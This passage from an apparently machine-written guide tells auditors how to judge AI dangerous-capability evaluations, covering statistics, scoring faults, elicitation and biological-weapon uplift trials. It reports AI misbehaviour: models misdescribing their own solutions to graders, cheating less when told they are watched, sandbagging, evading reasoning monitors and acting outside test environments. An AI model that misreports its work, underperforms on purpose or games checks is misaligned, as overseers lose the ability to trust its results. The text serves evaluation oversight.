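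Comparisons between models need their own error bars. The finding that Claude Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities rests largely on its modest difference from Mythos 5.1, so the relevant uncertainty is that of the difference. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' scores question by question, which removes shared variation, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In one of Miller's examples, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance by a third. In another, with invented data on 164 coding problems, one model trails the other by 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. A gap of seven points is consistent with these data, even though the difference is not statistically significant. To show that a new model is only slightly more capable, a company needs a narrow interval, because a wide one may mean only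 that the test was small.

An interval can also include values on both sides of a threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believes that internal use of the model does not double the pace of its AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi objects, citing an estimated 1.88-fold speed-up with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. How closely the estimate applies is somewhat uncertain, because METR's related figure of about 1.9 was for a different internal model. But if an estimate like this were the main evidence, it would be too strong to tell the board that the speed-up is "below the threshold."

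Some teams lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, to get more consistent results. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. It can also hide a danger, because a model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten at its normal setting may never give it at temperature zero.

### Scoring errors and faulty items

A large sample does not make a test result trustworthy if the scoring is wrong. The best-documented scoring errors come from public tests of coding and mathematics, which many people outside the companies have had reason to check.

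SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether a model can repair faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had audited problems that models often failed, so this figure does not describe the whole benchmark. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so OpenAI found faults in at least 16% of all the problems and did not examine the other 72.4%.

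Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a similar problem in FrontierMath, its own benchmark of advanced mathematics. The corrected version of June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors had persisted even though specialists wrote the problems and the benchmark was prominent. Tests of weapons-related ability get less outside scrutiny because developers have good reasons to keep the questions secret, so an auditor should not assume that these tests contain fewer mistakes.

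A test that rejects correct answers can record a dangerous success as a failure. This matters more when the test is meant to show that a model lacks a capability than when it compares products, where the fault lowers a model's score somewhat. Auditors should therefore check a sample of the recorded failures as well as the successes. They can also run the scoring program on a solution that an expert knows to be correct, which takes minutes and exposes many of these faults.

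Errors can also raise scores. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, which is known as contamination. This is fairly harmless when the claim is that a model can't do something, because contamination makes the model look more capable than it is. It is more serious in a test of good behaviour, where a model may have learned the expected answers without learning to behave that way elsewhere.

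Developers can be mistaken about what was in their own training data. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. It later corrected the card to say that the training data had also included the public test set, and it replaced a chart of scores on that test set with scores from a semi-private set not used in training. Anthropic also corrected the card for Opus 4.6, after an improved check flagged 11 cases in which the model had reached an answer on BrowseComp, a web-research test, by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. An auditor should welcome a change log like this and ask for one where none exists.

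When answers are long, another AI model often scores them. Kumari notes that such judges may favour longer answers or models from their own developer. In Anthropic's test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That task is unusually subjective, so the result is weak evidence of how well a judge would score answers about nerve agents. A developer therefore has to measure how often the judge agrees with experts on the material being graded.

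A judge's overall agreement with human experts can mislead when dangerous answers are rare. If 1% of answers are dangerous, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 99% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. The auditor should ask how many answers the experts called dangerous and what share of those the judge flagged.

A human reviewer who checks only a model's summary of its work could also overturn a correct finding. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of whether Claude Fable 5.2 cheats. The grader flagged some runs, and the model's own statements made those flags look like false alarms. A closer reading showed that the model had described its solutions inaccurately, giving numbers that differed from those in its code by enough to change what the solution did.

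### Whether the score stands for the danger

A precise and correctly marked score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is reported to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored them, which undermined the resulting claims. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

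In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) uses two questions that scientists ask when reading each other's papers: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? In her example, a paper claims that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster, so the measurement supports only the narrower claim that they contain less of it. A company draws the same kind of unsupported conclusion if it treats a model's biology exam score as a measure of how much practical help the model gives novices.

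Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) applies this concern to a developer's own tests. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. Most of the advice therefore concerns claims about safeguards and a model's inclinations, and an auditor should be careful about applying it to claims that a model lacks an ability.

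Refusal rates are Anthropic's main example of a poor measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on refusals while failing people in a crisis. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic wants developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, where many questions have legitimate uses, a rising refusal rate could mean better judgement or more refusals of legitimate questions. Anthropic also warns that results can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open-ended. An auditor can test for this by having the team reword a sample of items, reorder the answer options and run them again. If the score changes a lot, it partly depends on how the questions are presented.

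Two tests of nominally the same behaviour can also give different results. Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice used, the same model cheated about 30% of the time. The scenarios differ, so both figures could be correct, but neither is the model's general cheating rate. A board paper that quotes either figure should name the test.

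When a test measures a dangerous ability, the auditor can write out the steps that link the score to the harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm and how, and designing the test from that. Suppose an attacker would have to complete five steps, and experts judge that the third is both essential and the hardest for a person without help. If the model cannot assist with the third step, that is good evidence that it would not enable the attacker to cause the harm this way, even if the team tested nothing else. If it can, the team has learned only that the third step is no longer an obstacle. The argument from the model's failure does not hold if the attacker has a way around the third step or already has the skill to complete it, so an outside specialist should review the list of steps.

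Companies often leave this kind of reasoning out of what they publish. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from June 2025, argues that developers usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. A later critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues more narrowly that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes further than the evidence in the same card allows, partly because the model judges in the alignment assessment closely resemble the model they assess. It does not argue that the model is unsafe. Both critiques relied on published reports, but an internal auditor can ask for the missing reasoning, which may exist unpublished.

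### How hard the team tried

Better elicitation can raise a score substantially. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve, using the benchmark's standard harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% using a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the information that the model keeps at hand during a long task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

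ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score for comparing models, because the standard harness favours no developer. An auditor checking a claim that a model cannot do something needs the higher score, because attackers do not have to use a neutral harness and some will build their own. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a threshold of 80%, the team's choice of harness would have determined whether the model crossed it. The 37-point gap comes from one model on one benchmark, so it cannot be used to correct other scores, but it does show that a reported score is incomplete without the harness.

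*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considers it extremely likely that evaluations will miss some threats or draw out less than a model can do. One remedy is to give evaluators advantages that attackers lack. If well-equipped evaluators cannot get a model to perform, a less well-equipped attacker probably cannot either. An auditor should ask about four of these advantages:

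- *A version without refusals.* The auditor needs to know how the team removed the refusals and whether any remain in the transcripts. It is also worth comparing this version with the normal one on harmless tasks, in case the change damaged its abilities.
- *Tools.* The model should have what a capable attacker would give it, such as a browser, a place to run code and any specialist software the task needs.
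- *Computing budget.* This covers the number of attempts, the time allowed and the amount of text the model could generate while reasoning. Results at several budgets are much more informative than one. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the team found a minimum and not a ceiling.
- *Further training.* A short period of training on similar tasks often shows what a model can do more reliably than better prompts. It is essential for a model whose weights the company will release, because anyone can then do the same.

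The argument that evaluators can get more out of a model than attackers can depends on the weights being secure. A thief who copied the weights could also retrain the model and remove its refusals, which would eliminate the evaluators' advantage. If a claim that a model lacks a capability rests on limited elicitation, it therefore also needs evidence that the weights are safe from theft. A different team is responsible for that evidence, and a different audit may cover it.

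Safety measures can limit elicitation. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was reasonable because models had acted outside their test environments. But a model tested without a browser may do better when a customer gives it one, so an auditor should find out which tests from that period left out a tool that users have.

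A developer may itself report that a test was too weak. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, discusses a test of whether that model could choose good moments for harmful actions. Anthropic acknowledged that it had elicited the model too weakly to have much confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. A low score on such a test is very little evidence that the model lacks the ability, so the auditor should assess the rest of the argument without it.

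### When the model recognises the test

All the checks so far depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. A model can recognise a test and behave no differently, so evidence of awareness is not by itself evidence of sandbagging.

How a test result could be distorted depends on the claim it is used to support. Sandbagging would make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, and behaving better during tests would make a model's inclinations look safer than they are. Results for separate classifiers are less exposed, because a classifier is a different program and screens the text whether or not the main model has recognised the test. However, the main model still determines what text there is to screen.

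Measured evaluation awareness has risen. In an experimental training run that OpenAI reported in September 2025, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic used different methods, so the difference between 20.6% and 43% does not measure a trend.

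In Anthropic's method, an investigator reviews transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, using interpretability tools that read signs of what the model is representing internally. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, and 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored that high. This is a stronger finding than a model's passing remark that a task looks artificial, but it depends on the accuracy of both the readings and the judge.

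cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. A choice shaped by awareness could be a safer one or a more reckless one. Without that information, a board member who reads "43%" can't tell whether to trust the alignment results less, or by how much.

peralice tried to measure such an effect for one kind of behaviour. In a test environment that offered a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When a single added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The comparison is a good one because only the line changed. It covers one environment, though, and peralice calls work done in a couple of days very tentative. A company could repeat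 it across its own test suite at modest cost, and an auditor can ask why it has not.

Models that recognize they are being tested can behave worse in the test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being tested or scored. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking them even though the rates didn't match. An auditor could accept such a test as evidence that one model behaves better than another, but reject its percentage as a forecast of how often a model will behave well in real use.

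Both large developers report that the problem is growing. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes him and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, who still counts evaluation results among the best evidence available about safety. The two views are compatible, because evaluation results may be getting less reliable and still be among the best evidence available.

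Evaluators have responded by making tests more realistic. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a tool AISI built that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. OpenAI takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has different models continue them from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, a second model has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies can reveal the simulation. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so an auditor should ask when the team last checked its tests for realism.

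Sandbagging is harder to detect because the evidence is an absence of ability. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations to check for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic reasoned that a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at least once. If such a check finds nothing and the transcripts are independent, the zero-success formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of transcripts that contain sandbagging. That bound covers only sandbagging that shows in the text and that the grader detects, so it excludes a model that underperforms without writing down a reason.

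Checks that depend on a model's written reasoning may also be getting weaker. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. According to thezvi, monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. A developer that relied on reading transcripts for one model should therefore show that the method still works on the next.

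A model that is stronger overall than an earlier one but scores lower on a dangerous task deserves a closer look. thezvi noticed a slight drop of this kind in some of GPT-6.2's biological tests and raised sandbagging as a worry, without evidence that it had occurred. An auditor would first check whether the drop is within the error bars, whether the new model refused more often, and whether the team changed the harness. If none of these explains the drop, the team can train the model briefly on similar tasks. A sudden large gain would suggest that the model already had the ability. Training can also teach new abilities, so the team should train a comparison model in the same way.

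A developer can measure how often these methods miss sandbagging by training a few models to underperform, mixing them with normal ones and asking its evaluators to pick them out. Many companies test their staff similarly, by sending simulated phishing emails and counting how many people report them. Models trained to underperform may be easier to catch than one that came to do so by itself, so a good result would be encouraging but not conclusive. Without such a test, the auditor can tell the board that the company looked for sandbagging and what it found, but has no basis for saying how much it would have missed.

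## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so every test in this field measures performance on a substitute task, such as a quiz, a written plan or laboratory work with harmless materials. The less the substitute resembles the real task, the more an auditor has to assume to draw a conclusion about harm from the result.

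### From quizzes to laboratories

The table ranks the main forms of evidence, starting with the one furthest from real harm.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Whether the model can answer specialist questions | Whether anyone could put the answers to use |
| Long written task graded by experts | Whether the model improves a plan | Whether the plan would work |
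| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists find the model's help valuable | Whether less skilled people could get the same help |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete practical work more often with a model | Whether they could get materials, stay hidden and would want to cause harm |

In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. Of the three most common public tests, they consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by far the most informative. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it to measure how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Each question requires the test-taker to identify exactly which statements in a list are true, so a random guess on a list of five has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Expert virologists with internet access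 averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *AI and biological risk*, a forecasting essay, reports a score of 43.8% for OpenAI's o3 model, which did better than 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialities.

Two scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) may not cover the same questions. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, covers only the other 107, on which experts scored 21.1%.

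Ho and Berg point out that a model that does badly on knowledge tests probably adds little danger, because it lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, while one that does well might be dangerous or might only be good at tests. By June 2025, models scored high enough on almost every public biology test for their results to be ambiguous in this way. Knowledge tests then made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

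Written tasks come closer to what an attacker would do, but their pass marks can be hard to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude Opus 4 and some with only the internet. The group with Claude scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, below the fivefold increase that Anthropic had set as the sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noticed that the internet-only group averaged 25%, so five times that would be 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, but an internal auditor can look it up in the grading rubric.

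Expert red-teaming can reveal weaknesses that automated tests miss, such as poor strategic judgement, but it depends on very few people. A single expert judged whether Claude Opus 4 could substantially help other experts. MCNAIR estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human-run tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and counts only three who gave feedback on chemical weapons. An auditor should ask for each expert's separate grading, because an average of three opinions can hide one expert's serious concern.

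Only a laboratory trial shows whether people can carry out a model's advice, and it needs a comparison group that works without a model. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* explains that if both groups succeed often, the situation is dangerous, but the model did not cause the danger and safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI models were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the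 time, with their safety classifiers switched off.

Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave participants objectives and a well-equipped laboratory, but no protocols or technical help. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

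The researchers preregistered completion of all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus) as the trial's main outcome. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

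The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. For a difference that large, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power, which means a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Detecting a change in a much rarer event takes far more people. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% level and 80% power, each group needs about

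n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ the rate with them. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the numbers are

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 317

A trial would therefore need roughly 320 people per group to detect a doubling, about four times as many as this one had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and lowers the requirement to about 250 per group, still more than three times the actual number. They calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would probably have missed an effect of that size, even though it means models nearly doubled the success rate.

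The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability that the effect is positive was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance.

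Some weaker evidence also favors the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

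The trial shows that access to mid-2025 models was not enough to make most novices competent within eight weeks. Of the 77 people who had access, 73 did not complete the central sequence, even though some of these models outscored virologists on the VCT. The trial also makes an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for people like these. Most participants were undergraduates and about four-fifths studied science or engineering, so they reasonably matched the people many threat models describe.

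The trial found no difference in the main outcome, but it was too small to detect a doubling. An auditor should therefore object if a board paper says that it "found models do not help". Participants had an easier task than a real attacker in that they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they could study the subject only during sessions, and a determined attacker could spend more than the trial's eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

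### Bad advice or unskilled hands

How much a better model would help novices depends on why their success rates were low. It could help a great deal if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, but it might not help much if they failed because they lacked physical skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 finished it, which suggested that poor hands-on skill was the main problem. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and later used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 had both the right materials and a workable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the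 original figures.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with the wrong materials might have failed anyway. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is good reason to expect newer models to help more, although the researchers assessed the advice and not what novices would achieve by following it.

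The results are very different for work done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies used models from the same period, so newer models do not explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, interprets the gap as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

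The study by Zhang and colleagues was small, with ten participants who had no scientific background and 47 who had one. Novices using models outperformed experts on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This finding is relevant to any claim that safeguards keep the risk low, though these safeguards date from 2025.

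Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest public evidence is a small trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, that used written plans and no laboratory work. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its sources of evidence, but explains in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it may omit them for models that do not advance its frontier. An auditor should therefore find out which model the company's latest trial used. A developer that cites Hong and colleagues for a 2026 model needs a separate argument that the newer model gives no better advice.

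### How Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

The Opus 5 card defines Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds in full. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can functionally substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. This means that a well-resourced team with the model could do the whole job, from design to use, without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

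Anthropic says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 passes CB-1. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic already treated that way. Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis and with the same protections. Once a model has this status, Anthropic gives it to stronger successors without a new demonstration that they could help anyone build a weapon.

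Anthropic did determine that Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, although the model matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests and did slightly better on some. Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field. As with Opus 5.5, any doubt about the finding for the Mythos model therefore applies to this finding too. In the June card, copied in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

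Whether those two statements are consistent depends on how the wording of CB-2 changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. An auditor can test this by applying the old and new wordings to the same evidence on Mythos 5, since different results would mean that Anthropic changed the standard.

MCNAIR agrees that the later Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but doubts that Anthropic brought out the model's full ability in one automated test of biological design. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had one million tokens (the units of text it processes), worth about $50. MCNAIR estimates that this gave people two to ten times the model's resources. It also found no sign that an outside party had checked the chemical and biological findings before release, although Anthropic had arranged such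 reviews for other risks.

OpenAI's thresholds are similar. As *AI and biological risk* summarises them, a model is "High" if it can substantially assist novices in making known weapons. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process using connected equipment without human intervention. In April 2025 OpenAI described its models as close to being able to help novices in this way, and since July 2025 it has applied "High" as a precaution. When it released GPT-5 that August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it did not claim to have shown that the model couldn't.

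### What a precautionary classification means

Under an ordinary classification, a company adds protections once it has evidence that a model is dangerous, whereas under a precautionary one it adds them because it cannot show that the model is safe. The phrase "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" therefore describes a decision about protections and gives the board no estimate of how dangerous the model is.

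The reasoning is that leaving out needed safeguards could contribute to mass deaths, while adding unneeded ones slows down legitimate biologists and costs money. If the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second and the safeguards would prevent the harm, adding them is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A trial the size of the one in 2025 could not reduce the uncertainty that far. The case for adding safeguards is weaker if they work poorly, so a precautionary classification makes evidence about the safeguards more important.

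Once a company has put the protections for a threshold in place, it has less reason to keep measuring its models' capabilities. Anthropic states that a model's exact position then matters less and that the system card may discuss it in less detail. This is a sensible use of scarce specialists, but safeguards that are adequate for a model that gives a little help may be inadequate for one that gives a great deal, and a company that stops measuring won't know which it has. An auditor can ask for evidence of how much the danger has grown since the company first adopted those protections.

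An auditor should also ask why Anthropic responds to uncertainty with precaution at CB-1 but not at CB-2. Anthropic is uncertain whether its models have crossed CB-1 and assumes that they have. It also expressed uncertainty about CB-2 for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but concluded that neither had crossed it. The evidence that the models fall short of CB-2 may be stronger, since several experts identified specific weaknesses in them. If so, the company should be able to say how much doubt about CB-2 would trigger the same caution.

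### The dispute over what the tests measure

Some sceptics think that biology tests provide very little evidence about weapons, even when evaluators run them well. Their best-known objection concerns tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice may still fail to recognise them. Participants in both groups of the 2025 trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that demonstrations conveyed something that text did not.

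Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. Manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, while expert judgement about unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

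The trial supports part of this reply. Without a teacher or an AI model, 55.3% of the internet group learned to grow cells to the required standard. But more than 90% of that group failed to complete the central sequence, so learning separate skills was not enough. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the details would be hazardous, but an internal auditor could have a specialist with the right clearance review it.

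Obtaining materials and equipment is another obstacle. Ho and Berg cite virologists who describe suitable laboratories as expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They also give the counterargument that many people already have access to one. The 2025 trial cannot resolve this disagreement because every participant had a working laboratory. A company's claim about this obstacle must be based on a threat model that covers what each type of attacker could plausibly obtain.

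Capability tests also don't measure intent. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people who work on biological risk point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. More recent evidence comes from developers' monitoring. enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek account of an analysis in that newspaper, reports that Anthropic blocked pathogen-related requests that appeared to come from state laboratories. Such requests suggest that some users want this help, but they don't establish whether those users could have built a weapon with it. The same article quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited and expects more danger from models designed specifically for biology.

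Almost all the detailed public evidence concerns biology. The VCT and the trials by Hong and by Zhang do not cover making chemical weapons, which involves different materials and skills, so an auditor should not use biological results as a substitute for missing chemical ones.

Critics and defenders of biological safeguards agree that the evidence is weak, and disagree mostly about who bears the burden of proof while it remains so. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls for precise threat models and realistic, properly controlled experiments, and argues that policy should not rely on or require assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. Ho and Berg also conclude that existing tests give no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But because the tests could not rule this out either, they consider Anthropic's stronger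 protections for Claude Opus 4 largely justified. An auditor doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, but can check which position the company's safety framework takes and whether the company applied it consistently.

### Forecasts that turn scores into risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to link test scores to actual harm by surveying biology experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction. They estimated the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, meaning one causing more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. *AI and biological risk* gives their median answers, before and after supposing that AI could match a top-performing team of human experts on the VCT. The last column converts each annual figure into a ten-year risk, assuming the annual risk stays constant.

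| Group and condition | Annual risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experts, baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Biology experts, AI matches the team | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters, baseline | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters, AI matches the team | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The two groups start from similar estimates, but a model reaching the specified test score makes the biologists' estimate five times as high, while the superforecasters' does not quite double. That score is set by a top-performing team, which would score higher than most individuals, whereas the o3 result compares a model with individual virologists. Both groups' estimates cover human-caused catastrophes of every origin, so neither is an estimate of the risk from one company's model.

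Forecasters in this field have made at least one poor prediction. Before the outcome of the 2025 trial was known, specialists and superforecasters in a separate survey predicted that novices would have success rates of 12.0% without AI models and 27.0% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. This is only one trial, and it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, if a risk report uses such forecasts to quantify catastrophic risk, the auditor should ask how the conclusion would change if the forecasters were wrong by a similar margin.

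## Evidence on cyberattack capability

Evaluators can let a model attack real software, or a working copy of a company's network, inside a closed environment and see whether it gets in. Breaking in is direct evidence that the model can carry out such an attack, although the test environment may be easier to attack than a real target. Evaluators of biological risk have to infer the danger from a quiz or from work with harmless materials.

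OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives clearer evidence on cyberattack capability than on biology. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and acknowledges that laboratory studies could change that conclusion. On one multiple-choice biology test with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% or 90%, depending on whether OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The most important cyber evidence is a set of working exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw in software to make it do what an attacker wants. Experts can run an exploit to see whether it works.

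### Hacking puzzles

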